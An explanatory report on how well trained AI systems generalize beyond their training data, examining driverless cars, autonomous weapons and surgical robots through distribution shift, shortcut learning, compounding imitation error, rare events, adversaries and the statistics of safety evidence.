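# Do current AI systems generalize well enough for autonomous driving, military use and surgery?

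## What generalization and handing over control mean

In machine learning, generalization means performing well on cases that were not in the data a system learned from. It matters most where people let a system act without checking each action first. In 2026 that includes driverless taxis, some military drones and, so far only in experiments, surgical robots. The record of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how hard generalization can be to judge. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that on city streets in California, Arizona and Texas, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury or fatal crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Yet in November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to *California bans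 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

Both facts can be true. The crash figures cover 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, so the comparison excludes freeway driving by humans too. A crash rate also averages over millions of mostly ordinary miles, and it misses cases where a car enters a closed lane without crashing. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries when three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101.

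### Training data and distribution shift

The systems in this report learn at least part of their task from examples, whereas older software followed rules that engineers wrote. These examples, called training data, include street scenes with every cyclist labelled, infrared images of vehicles, and videos of surgeons at work. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until its outputs match the examples closely enough.

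The distribution of the data is how often each kind of case appears in it, and in what combinations. For example, recordings from Phoenix contain a lot of dry road and strong sun, and almost no snow. To check generalization, engineers usually train a system on some of the examples and test it on the rest. A good score shows that the system has done more than memorize. But the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the score reliably predicts performance only in similar conditions.

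A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. It can raise the error rate even when every kind of case appeared in training. Consider a hypothetical driving system that makes a mistake in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary scenes and 1 of every 10 scenes with roadworks. Where roadworks make up 1 scene in 1,000, it makes about 2 mistakes per 10,000 scenes overall. On a route where they make up 1 scene in 50, the same software makes about 21, roughly ten times as many, solely because roadworks are more common.

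Inputs unlike anything in the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution, are harder to reason about. For these, we usually have no measured error rate to put into the average, so we can't do the calculation above.

### Three kinds of generalization

Generalization involves three separate abilities, so whether an AI system "generalizes" has no simple yes-or-no answer: coping with new examples of a familiar kind, doing a familiar task in new conditions, and dealing with situations that nobody foresaw. The examples below illustrate these abilities, though the last row is imperfect because anyone who writes a situation down has already foreseen it.

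| | Driving | War | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New examples** | A familiar type of junction, with cars and pedestrians in an arrangement the system has not met | Another tank of a model in the training images, on similar ground in similar light | Another gallbladder, with its duct and artery in slightly different places |
| **New conditions** | Keeping to a lane on snow, after training on dry roads | The same model of tank under a camouflage net, filmed by a different camera | Clipping the same duct in a living patient, who breathes and bleeds |
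| **Unforeseen situations** | A landslide has carried off half the road, and a resident is directing traffic through a garden | The tank's crew climb out and try to surrender to the drone | A piece of an instrument breaks off and disappears behind the liver |

Each ability needs its own evidence. A test on held-back data directly measures performance on new examples, and large samples are easy to collect. To test performance in new conditions, engineers have to specify each condition and gather cases in it, for example by driving through a winter in a northern city or running trials on live animals. They cannot write tests in advance for unforeseen situations, but they can examine the system's fallback, which is what it does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping or asking a person for help. They can also monitor its performance over a long period of use.

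The boundaries also move. Once a strange situation has occurred, engineers can train the system on recordings or simulated variations of it. This mostly works in the engineers' favour on the road, but in war an opponent is trying to create situations the system hasn't been trained for. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with jamming, spoofing and decoys.

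### Operating conditions

One way to reduce distribution shift is to restrict where a system works. Its operating conditions are the stated places, roads, weather, targets or procedures it is meant to work in. Engineers of driverless cars call these conditions the "operational design domain". The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering association SAE International. One of its examples is a system that works only on well-marked freeways that are not under construction, in slow traffic and fair weather. Another is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

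The manufacturer chooses these limits, and road conditions can change during a drive, such as when rain starts or lane markings disappear for a stretch. Under the SAE definitions, a system that drives itself has to detect when such a change calls for fallback, and it can get this wrong.

A vehicle can still meet unfamiliar situations while staying within its limits. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that comes upon unannounced roadworks inside its operating conditions and signals that it cannot get past. A remote worker sends it a new path around the site, and the vehicle drives the path itself. This is called remote assistance, in which people help a vehicle from a distance without steering it. Waymo uses remote assistance, so "driverless" in its case means that nobody in the car is driving, though people elsewhere may still help.

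The military and medical equivalents are looser. Under the Pentagon directive, senior officials must review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. In surgery, the closest equivalent is the set of procedures for which a regulator has cleared a device.

### Degrees of control

Handing over control means letting a system act without requiring a person to approve or correct each action in time. The timing matters because a supervisor with half a second to notice an error and react has little control, even though they are present.

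The SAE scale sorts driving systems into six levels by which parts of the driving the system and the person each do. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 system does both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. A Level 3 system does all of the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when it sends a request. A Level 4 system can also bring the car to safety without a person's help, for instance by pulling over, so a passenger can sleep. Waymo's taxis are at this level. Unlike the lower levels, a Level 5 system isn't limited to certain places or weather and can drive wherever a typical human driver reasonably could.

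A high automation level is weak evidence that a system generalizes broadly. SAE International treats the level separately from the operating conditions, and gives the example of airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have been Level 4 for decades. Barriers keep almost everything unexpected out of their way. A Level 3 system on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more ability. The levels also describe the role a manufacturer designed a system to fill, not how well it performs, so a Level 4 car that drives into a closed lane is still Level 4.

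For weapons, the main dividing line is who selects the target. In the Pentagon's terms:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but an operator can intervene and stop it.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack without further human action. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a subset of these.

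Academic writers more often talk of a person "in the loop", who approves each strike, or "on the loop", who can only veto one. If no person has either role, the human is "out of the loop". These terms match the Pentagon's definitions only roughly, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, partly because an operator may select a group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank in general does not. In a hard case from the essay, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for individual tanks, software is in effect judging which ones belonged to the formation, and it is unclear whether the operator's approval still covers those strikes.

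Terminal guidance and target recognition are two kinds of drone software that are easy to confuse. Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last stretch to a target already chosen. Target recognition finds and classifies possible targets in sensor data. A weapon can use either and still be semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides what to attack. But they differ in how much they must generalize. Terminal guidance has to track one object, already picked out by a person, for a short time, while target recognition has to tell a tank from a tractor, or one army's tank from another's, on ground that may look nothing like the training images.

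A weapon's category also depends on how soldiers use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each potential target, so Just Security classes the drone, as used, as semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone, by contrast, has been able to find and destroy enemy radar emitters on its own since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Like the airport shuttle, it is highly autonomous but has a narrow task.

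For surgery, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale in the journal *Science Robotics* in 2017. With no autonomy, the robot follows the surgeon's commands. With robot assistance, it offers some mechanical help, such as resisting a movement toward a forbidden area, while the surgeon stays in continuous control. With task autonomy, it performs a single task that the surgeon starts, such as sewing a row of stitches. With conditional autonomy, it also generates a plan, which the surgeon selects or approves. With high autonomy, it would be able to make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and with full autonomy, it would need no doctor.

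Despite its name, robotic surgery in hospitals is mostly at or near the bottom of this scale. With the widely used da Vinci robots, a surgeon at a console controls the camera and the instruments and remains responsible for the operation, as Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. A newer version lets the surgeon feel how hard the instruments push and pull, which makes it a better tool but gives it no more authority. Good outcomes from these operations are therefore not evidence that a robot could manage alone, because the surgeon adapts when the anatomy is unusual.

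The three scales divide control differently partly because the tasks are structured differently. A strike is a separate event, and a person can approve it beforehand if there is time. An operation consists of steps, which a surgeon can authorize one at a time. Driving requires small corrections many times a second, and no one can approve each of them. Anyone who wants a driverless car therefore has to trust the system for a whole trip, or at least until it stops and signals for help.

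### Where each domain stands in December 2026

Autonomous driving has gone furthest in ordinary civilian use. Waymo runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It has paused freeway rides nationwide, which affects the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In war, armies use drones that can finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, and Russia has deployed at least one, the V2U, that can reportedly choose its own. The Pentagon has neither announced nor expressly ruled out offensive weapons that choose their own targets. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*),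 and in 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive that contains the definitions above. In surgery, surgeons still control the operation. The most advanced autonomous work on soft tissue has been done only on animals and on ex vivo organs, which are organs removed from the body. In 2025, a robot completed the steps of a gallbladder removal on eight ex vivo gallbladders.

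## Why trained systems fail in unfamiliar conditions

The hypothetical driving system described above, running the same software, made about ten times as many mistakes on a route with more roadworks. Failures caused by a change in how often familiar cases occur are the easiest to calculate. Other failures come from what the system learned in training, from its own earlier mistakes, from situations too rare to appear in the data, and from people who try to make it fail.

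### Shift in inputs

Let x be a kind of input, such as a scene with roadworks, and let e(x) be how often the system gets that kind wrong. If p(x) is the share of x in the training distribution and q(x) is its share in use, the expected error rates are as follows, where Σ means adding up over all kinds of input:

Error in training conditions = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Error in use = Σ q(x) · e(x)

Multiplying and dividing the second formula by p(x) links the two:

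Error in use = Σ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · e(x)

So engineers can estimate the error rate on a new route from old test data by counting each test case q(x)/p(x) times, a method called importance weighting. In the example, roadworks went from 1 scene in 1,000 to 1 in 50, so each roadworks scene counts 20 times and each ordinary scene slightly less than once. This gives 21 mistakes per 10,000 scenes, as before.

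The method assumes that the correct response to each input is the same in both places, which statisticians call covariate shift. It also needs enough examples of whatever has become more common. A test set of 10,000 old scenes contains only about 10 with roadworks, and the system makes a mistake in one of those on average. More than a third of such test sets would contain no roadworks mistakes, and the estimated mistake rate for the new route would then be about 1 per 10,000. With two roadworks mistakes, it would be about 41 per 10,000. Shrinking the weights toward 1 gives steadier results but leaves part of the shift uncorrected. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best compromise depends on things engineers usually don't know, such as how severe the shift is. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026)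 points out that much of the theory also assumes that the ratio q(x)/p(x) has an upper limit or is known exactly. Neither assumption is safe in a new city.

Where the training data contain no examples, p(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that importance weighting can't be applied in this case without modification. If a company has no recordings of snow, any error rate it gives for snow depends on an assumption about how closely driving on snow resembles something it has recorded.

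Some theory covers this case too, at the price of giving only an upper limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for systems that sort inputs into two classes, such as "vehicle" and "not a vehicle". With high probability:

Error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + ½D + S + λ

- The error in the old domain is what an ordinary test measures.
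- D measures how different the two domains look to this type of system. Take any two rules that the system could have learned, and compare how often they disagree in the old domain and in the new one. The largest such gap is ½D. Engineers can estimate it without labelling any data from the new domain, roughly by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier does this easily, D is large.
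- S allows for chance in the samples used to estimate D. It equals 4√[(2d·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m], where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, d measures how flexible the type of system is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- λ is the combined error, over both domains, of the single rule that does best on the two together. It is large when the same input calls for different answers in the two places. For example, a tank of a certain model may belong to the enemy in the training images and to an ally in the next war.

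The proof compares the trained system with that best joint rule. In the new domain, the system's error is at most the joint rule's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½D higher than in the old domain, where it is at most the sum of their errors.

If the old error is 2%, ½D is 10% and λ is 1%, then the new error is at most 13%, ignoring S. For modern neural networks, though, the bound is mostly useful for thinking about the problem, not for calculating error rates. With a million examples from each domain and a d of one million, S alone is about 21, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Engineers also can't measure λ without correct answers from the new domain, which they usually lack. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions about the two distributions are needed for learning to carry over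 at all. Some such assumption is always necessary, and a good score in the old domain doesn't show whether it holds.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A test score doesn't show which features of the input a system relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

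"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails under different conditions. In one example, a network learned to tell stars from moons. It could have sorted the training images by at least three features, namely shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data favoured shape, which is the feature people had in mind. In another example, a system detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

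In the X-ray case the shortcut raised the test score, so any system trained only for that score would tend to learn it. But systems trained in the same way can also differ from each other arbitrarily. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many systems that score equally well on held-back data. They trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

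D'Amour's team found a similar effect in a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions, again differing only in random initialization, performed similarly on the types of camera used in training, but their results varied more on a new type. This seems important for any system that engineers retrain regularly. A new version with the same test score may behave differently in conditions the test leaves out, so the old version's good results in those conditions may not carry over.

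These two studies are six years old, and models and datasets have become much larger since. Greater scale helps with some kinds of shift. In 2020, D'Amour's team found that a larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for the smaller one. But the accuracy of its copies still varied about eight times as much on those pictures as on ordinary images.

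Newer evidence gives less reason to expect that larger models will avoid shortcuts, and more reason to expect that better data will help. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports tests of 194 models that match images with text. One test used composite pictures of city cars and country cars, in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead. The score is a model's accuracy on the worst combination of car, background and object, such as a pickup truck on a city street next to a traffic light. Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, where the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68. On the composite pictures, the correlation was 0.05, practically zero. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 86%, 74% and 31% on the worst combination.

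Both the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.41) and its quality still mattered on the misleading pictures. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 79% on the worst combination, compared with 54% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The models had at most 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the result may not hold for much larger ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them, though stronger models have come out since. Extra training on synthetic examples helped the models with unfamiliar misleading patterns but lowered their overall performance. Larger models can also do worse when data are scarce. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), a larger model did better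 under two kinds of shift, but on images of tissue from unfamiliar hospitals it did worse than a model less than a fifth of its size.

Robots are a closer comparison for driving and surgery, because they have to act on what they see. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined robot controllers trained on a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, three of these controllers consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The recordings of the two tasks came from different laboratories and looked different, and the controllers had apparently learned to choose the task from the scene's appearance.

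Xing's team traces this to how the data was assembled. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and have no tasks or camera positions in common. The researchers measure how strongly the camera position reveals the task, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and show that the result equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the two laboratories' data, in bits. If each laboratory uses two tasks and two camera positions equally often, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. With sixteen of each, C is 16 and the result is 0.2. Recording more episodes with the same tasks and camera positions does not change the result. If the laboratories share some tasks and positions, the link can weaken further. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for robot controllers in general: more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation. A million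 more miles on the same sunny streets would therefore do little to stop a car from relying on cues that are valid only there.

### Compounding error

A self-driving car or surgical robot affects its own later inputs, whereas inputs have so far been treated as separate, as in a set of photographs. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, its next camera image shows the road from a position that the human driver it learned from may never have been in.

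This is a particular problem for imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce what human experts did in recorded examples. The experts rarely make bad mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of trouble. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed what this can cost. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have been in, and the task has T steps. Then:

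Expected cost of imitator ≤ expected cost of expert + T²ε

Here each step carries a penalty of at most 1. The extra penalty can grow with the square of the task's length because a longer task offers more chances for a first mistake and leaves more steps after it. A mistake near the start can leave the imitator in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, where it may err every time. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a task of 100 steps, the extra penalty can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only one step, it would be at most 0.1.

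Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The imitator performs the task, and an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Engineers add these answers to the training data, retrain the system and repeat. The data then cover situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to, and the bound on the extra cost falls to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

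If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, as when a car is slightly off centre in its lane, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. But if the mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. For example, a surgeon who takes over after a robot has cut the wrong duct can limit the harm but can't reverse the cut.

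In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic growth is partly due to how engineers train the imitator. If training measures error with the logarithmic loss and the imitator uses the same learned rule at every step, the growth can become linear in the length of the task. If the total possible penalty is held fixed as the task gets longer, the dependence on length can disappear. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this.

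In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, rather than actions chosen from a list. They proved that a simple imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the task's length, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. In a simulation built to be hard, sending no commands at all eventually did better than every imitator they trained. The proof concerns the worst case, and they also found ways around it, such as having the system commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) and recording experts in a wider range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Imitators may therefore still succeed at long tasks, but their success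 at single steps is weak evidence that they will.

Long procedures are demanding even without this kind of compounding. The gallbladder procedure that a robot completed on eight ex vivo organs had 17 steps, according to the trade publication Periop Leader (2025). If a robot succeeded at each step 99% of the time, the steps were independent, and one failure spoiled the procedure, all 17 steps would succeed about 84% of the time (0.99^17), and roughly one procedure in six would fail. For the whole procedure to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.94% of the time.

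If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten of its slips, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its rate for the whole procedure rises from 84% to about 98%. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, designed the gallbladder robot to correct itself in this way. One part of the system plans in words and can issue corrections, such as moving a gripper to one side, and another part turns the words into movements. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some of them, people deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. In the trials, the robot missed grasps and overshot, and corrected itself. That is good evidence that it can recover from small slips like those it had practised. The trials don't show whether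 it can recover from problems such as bleeding, because they used organs outside the body, which don't bleed.

### Rare situations

Situations on the road have a long-tailed distribution, in which a few kinds make up most driving and a very large number of others are each rare but significant in total. To build the dataset described in *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's researchers automatically searched their driving records for challenging, unusual scenes. Only 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data, qualified, and human review reduced this to 0.03%.

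A made-up example shows why collecting more data brings diminishing returns. Suppose a system needs about ten examples of a kind of situation to learn it, and that the unusual kinds are distributed like this, with further rows continuing the pattern:

| Number of kinds | How often each kind occurs | Driving needed for about ten examples of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 10,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
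| 100 | Once in 100,000 miles | 1 million miles |
| 1,000 | Once in 1 million miles | 10 million miles |
| 10,000 | Once in 10 million miles | 100 million miles |

The cases in each row together produce one unusual encounter per 1,000 miles. A system needs 100,000 miles of data to eliminate the first row's encounters, 900,000 more to eliminate the second's, and another 9 million to eliminate the third's. Real frequencies won't follow such a neat pattern, and a system that can apply what it learned from one kind of obstacle to another needs fewer examples. Simulation can also supply rare cases cheaply, but only those that someone thinks of.

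*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that rarity is so hard to handle because driving environments also vary in many ways at once. A child running into the road is rare, and a child doing so at dusk, in rain, from behind a parked van is much rarer. It also points out that medical diagnosis has the same problem.

In two studies, driving systems gained less from additional data as their training sets grew. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained systems on up to 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far their planned paths ended from where the human driver went. It estimates that reducing this distance by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and reducing it by 3% about 29,000. The paper notes that its extrapolation method tends to be slightly optimistic. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the performance of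 systems trained by imitation approached a plateau in a simulator after about 20,000 training scenes.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving and found that performance kept improving as a power law of the computing power spent on training. In a simple power law, each doubling of computing power reduces the error by the same percentage, so the error keeps falling, but each further gain takes more computing power. None of these curves directly measures performance in the long tail of rare situations, because they average over scenes that are mostly ordinary. A system could improve steadily on them and still mishandle a situation that comes up once in ten million miles.

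### Opponents

Natural conditions such as snow don't become more common because a system handles them badly, so a weakness that shows up in one case in 100,000 does little damage on average. An opponent, however, can look for that weakness and deliberately create the situation that exposes it.

A target-recognition system might miss any vehicle covered with branches in one particular pattern. By accident, this might happen to 1 vehicle in 100,000. Once the crews find out, they can cover nearly all their vehicles this way, and the system's miss rate goes from negligible to almost total without any change in its software. In the notation used above, natural conditions determine q(x) independently of e(x), whereas an opponent chooses q(x) to maximize the total error. The average error rate from testing then matters less than the worst error rate among the inputs the opponent can produce.

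Opponents have to discover a system's weakness, often without access to its software, and find a practical way to exploit it, which limits them considerably. A covering that hides a tank but keeps it from moving or firing isn't much use. The defenders can also retrain their system, so the outcome depends partly on who adapts faster.

Scale helps somewhat against deliberate attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 36 image-recognition models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a model ten times larger reduced the attacks' success rate by 13.4%, and ten times more data reduced it by 3.2%. At that rate, 10,000 times more data would reduce it by about 12 or 13%. Some models trained on carefully chosen images resisted attacks better than others trained on far more. *Unifying Adversarial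 Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a model that rates text, and the middle one, not the largest, generally resisted attacks best.

Another defence is to train a system on examples of attacks, but this may not protect it against different ones. When Zimmerli's team did this, their models got better at handling changes in structure but not changes in colour. An opponent who notices such a gap will switch to attacks that exploit it. The weather in Phoenix will be much the same next year, but an enemy's methods can change within weeks, leaving a success rate measured in combat out of date.

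## How much evidence is needed before a system may act alone

Before a system is allowed to act without human checks, someone has to decide how many good results are enough. When failures are rare but serious, that number can be surprisingly large, even if conditions never change. If the conditions or the software change, some of the evidence no longer applies.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

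(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such test series would have no failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that. Each failure raises the bound, to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two.

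The robot that completed its procedure on all eight ex vivo gallbladders had too few trials for the shortcut, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/8), puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 31%. A robot that failed one time in five would still have a 17% chance of eight successes in a row. Eight trials can show that a procedure is feasible, but they are weak evidence of its safety. If surgeons caused a certain serious injury in 1 of every 300 operations (an invented figure), a team would need about 900 robot operations without that injury to show with the same confidence that the robot does no worse.

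### Test miles

Serious failures are much rarer in driving, at least per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without causing a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

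Kalra and Paddock also asked harder questions, and did the same calculations for injuries and crashes:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
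| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The number in the second row is so much higher because it takes many failures to measure a rate precisely. If a test produces x failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. For a margin of 20%, x has to be about 96, and at the human rate it takes 8.8 billion miles of driving to reach 96 deaths.

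For the third row, the required distance is:

n = λ₁ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's true rate. The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the gap between the rates is squared, large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate than small ones. A car that caused half as many deaths as human drivers would need about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion, though the formula is only rough for so few deaths.

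In 2016 these distances seemed out of reach, since Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in seven years. In 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to the company figures that Teoh and colleagues used. At that pace, a fleet can drive enough miles within a few years for researchers to answer most questions about injuries. Questions about deaths take longer, unless the fleet's death rate is very different from that of human drivers.

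The result also depends on the human benchmark, the rate at which people fail at the same task in comparable conditions. RAND's figure of 1.09 covers all American roads and motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times higher than the average. The overall rate also changes over time and was 1.73 in 1994. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, so the human rates in the table are probably too low. Kalra and Paddock treated the benchmark as exactly known, but note that allowing for its uncertainty would make the required distances even longer.

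Mileage doesn't have to be the only evidence, though. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who defends RAND's conclusion but limits it to people who rely only on accident-free driving. Suppose that inspections and simulations have left two possibilities: a 90% chance that a car causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and a 10% chance that it causes ten times as many. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls to about 0.5%, because a car that dangerous would have caused about three deaths on average by then. But the example leaves out cars that are slightly worse than human drivers, and 30 million miles would do almost nothing to rule those out.

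### Faults that an average hides

A company can log many miles and still miss a serious fault. Suppose a car always mishandles a situation it meets once every 50,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those mistakes injures someone. The fault causes one injury per 50 million miles, or 0.02 per million. RAND puts the rate for human drivers at 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, so the fault adds less than 3% of that, too little to notice in a crash rate. In 10 million miles, the car would mishandle the situation about 200 times, and there is an 82% chance that nobody would be hurt.

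The fault matters even though it does so little harm, because the car hasn't learned to handle the situation and the low injury rate depends on circumstances that can change. On a route where the situation comes up once in 500 miles, the same fault would cause 2 injuries per million miles, more than twice the human rate from all causes. The mistake may also be more dangerous in some places, such as where road workers stand close to traffic.

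All the cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they may all misread a set of traffic cones that only some human drivers might misread. A storm that knocks out traffic lights across a city could trigger the same fault in hundreds of cars on one evening. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, so it understates the risk of many failures at once.

This kind of fault is much easier to find by counting mishandled situations than by counting injuries, because 200 mistakes are hard to overlook if someone records them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require companies to report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions. But a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane might not fall into any of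 these categories.

Near misses are another source of evidence, and because they happen more often than crashes, measures based on them can give earlier warnings. The European Commission tested two simple warning signs on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The better one, distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the data came from human drivers, and an automated car may crash without obvious near misses beforehand.

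### When old results stop applying

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use and that the system stays the same.

Moving a system to a new city breaks the first assumption through distribution shift, so a clean record in the old city gives no firm upper bound on the failure rate in the new one. The old miles are still some evidence, since most driving in Phoenix and Atlanta is similar. How much weight to give them depends on a judgement about how the cities differ, which is not part of the rule of three.

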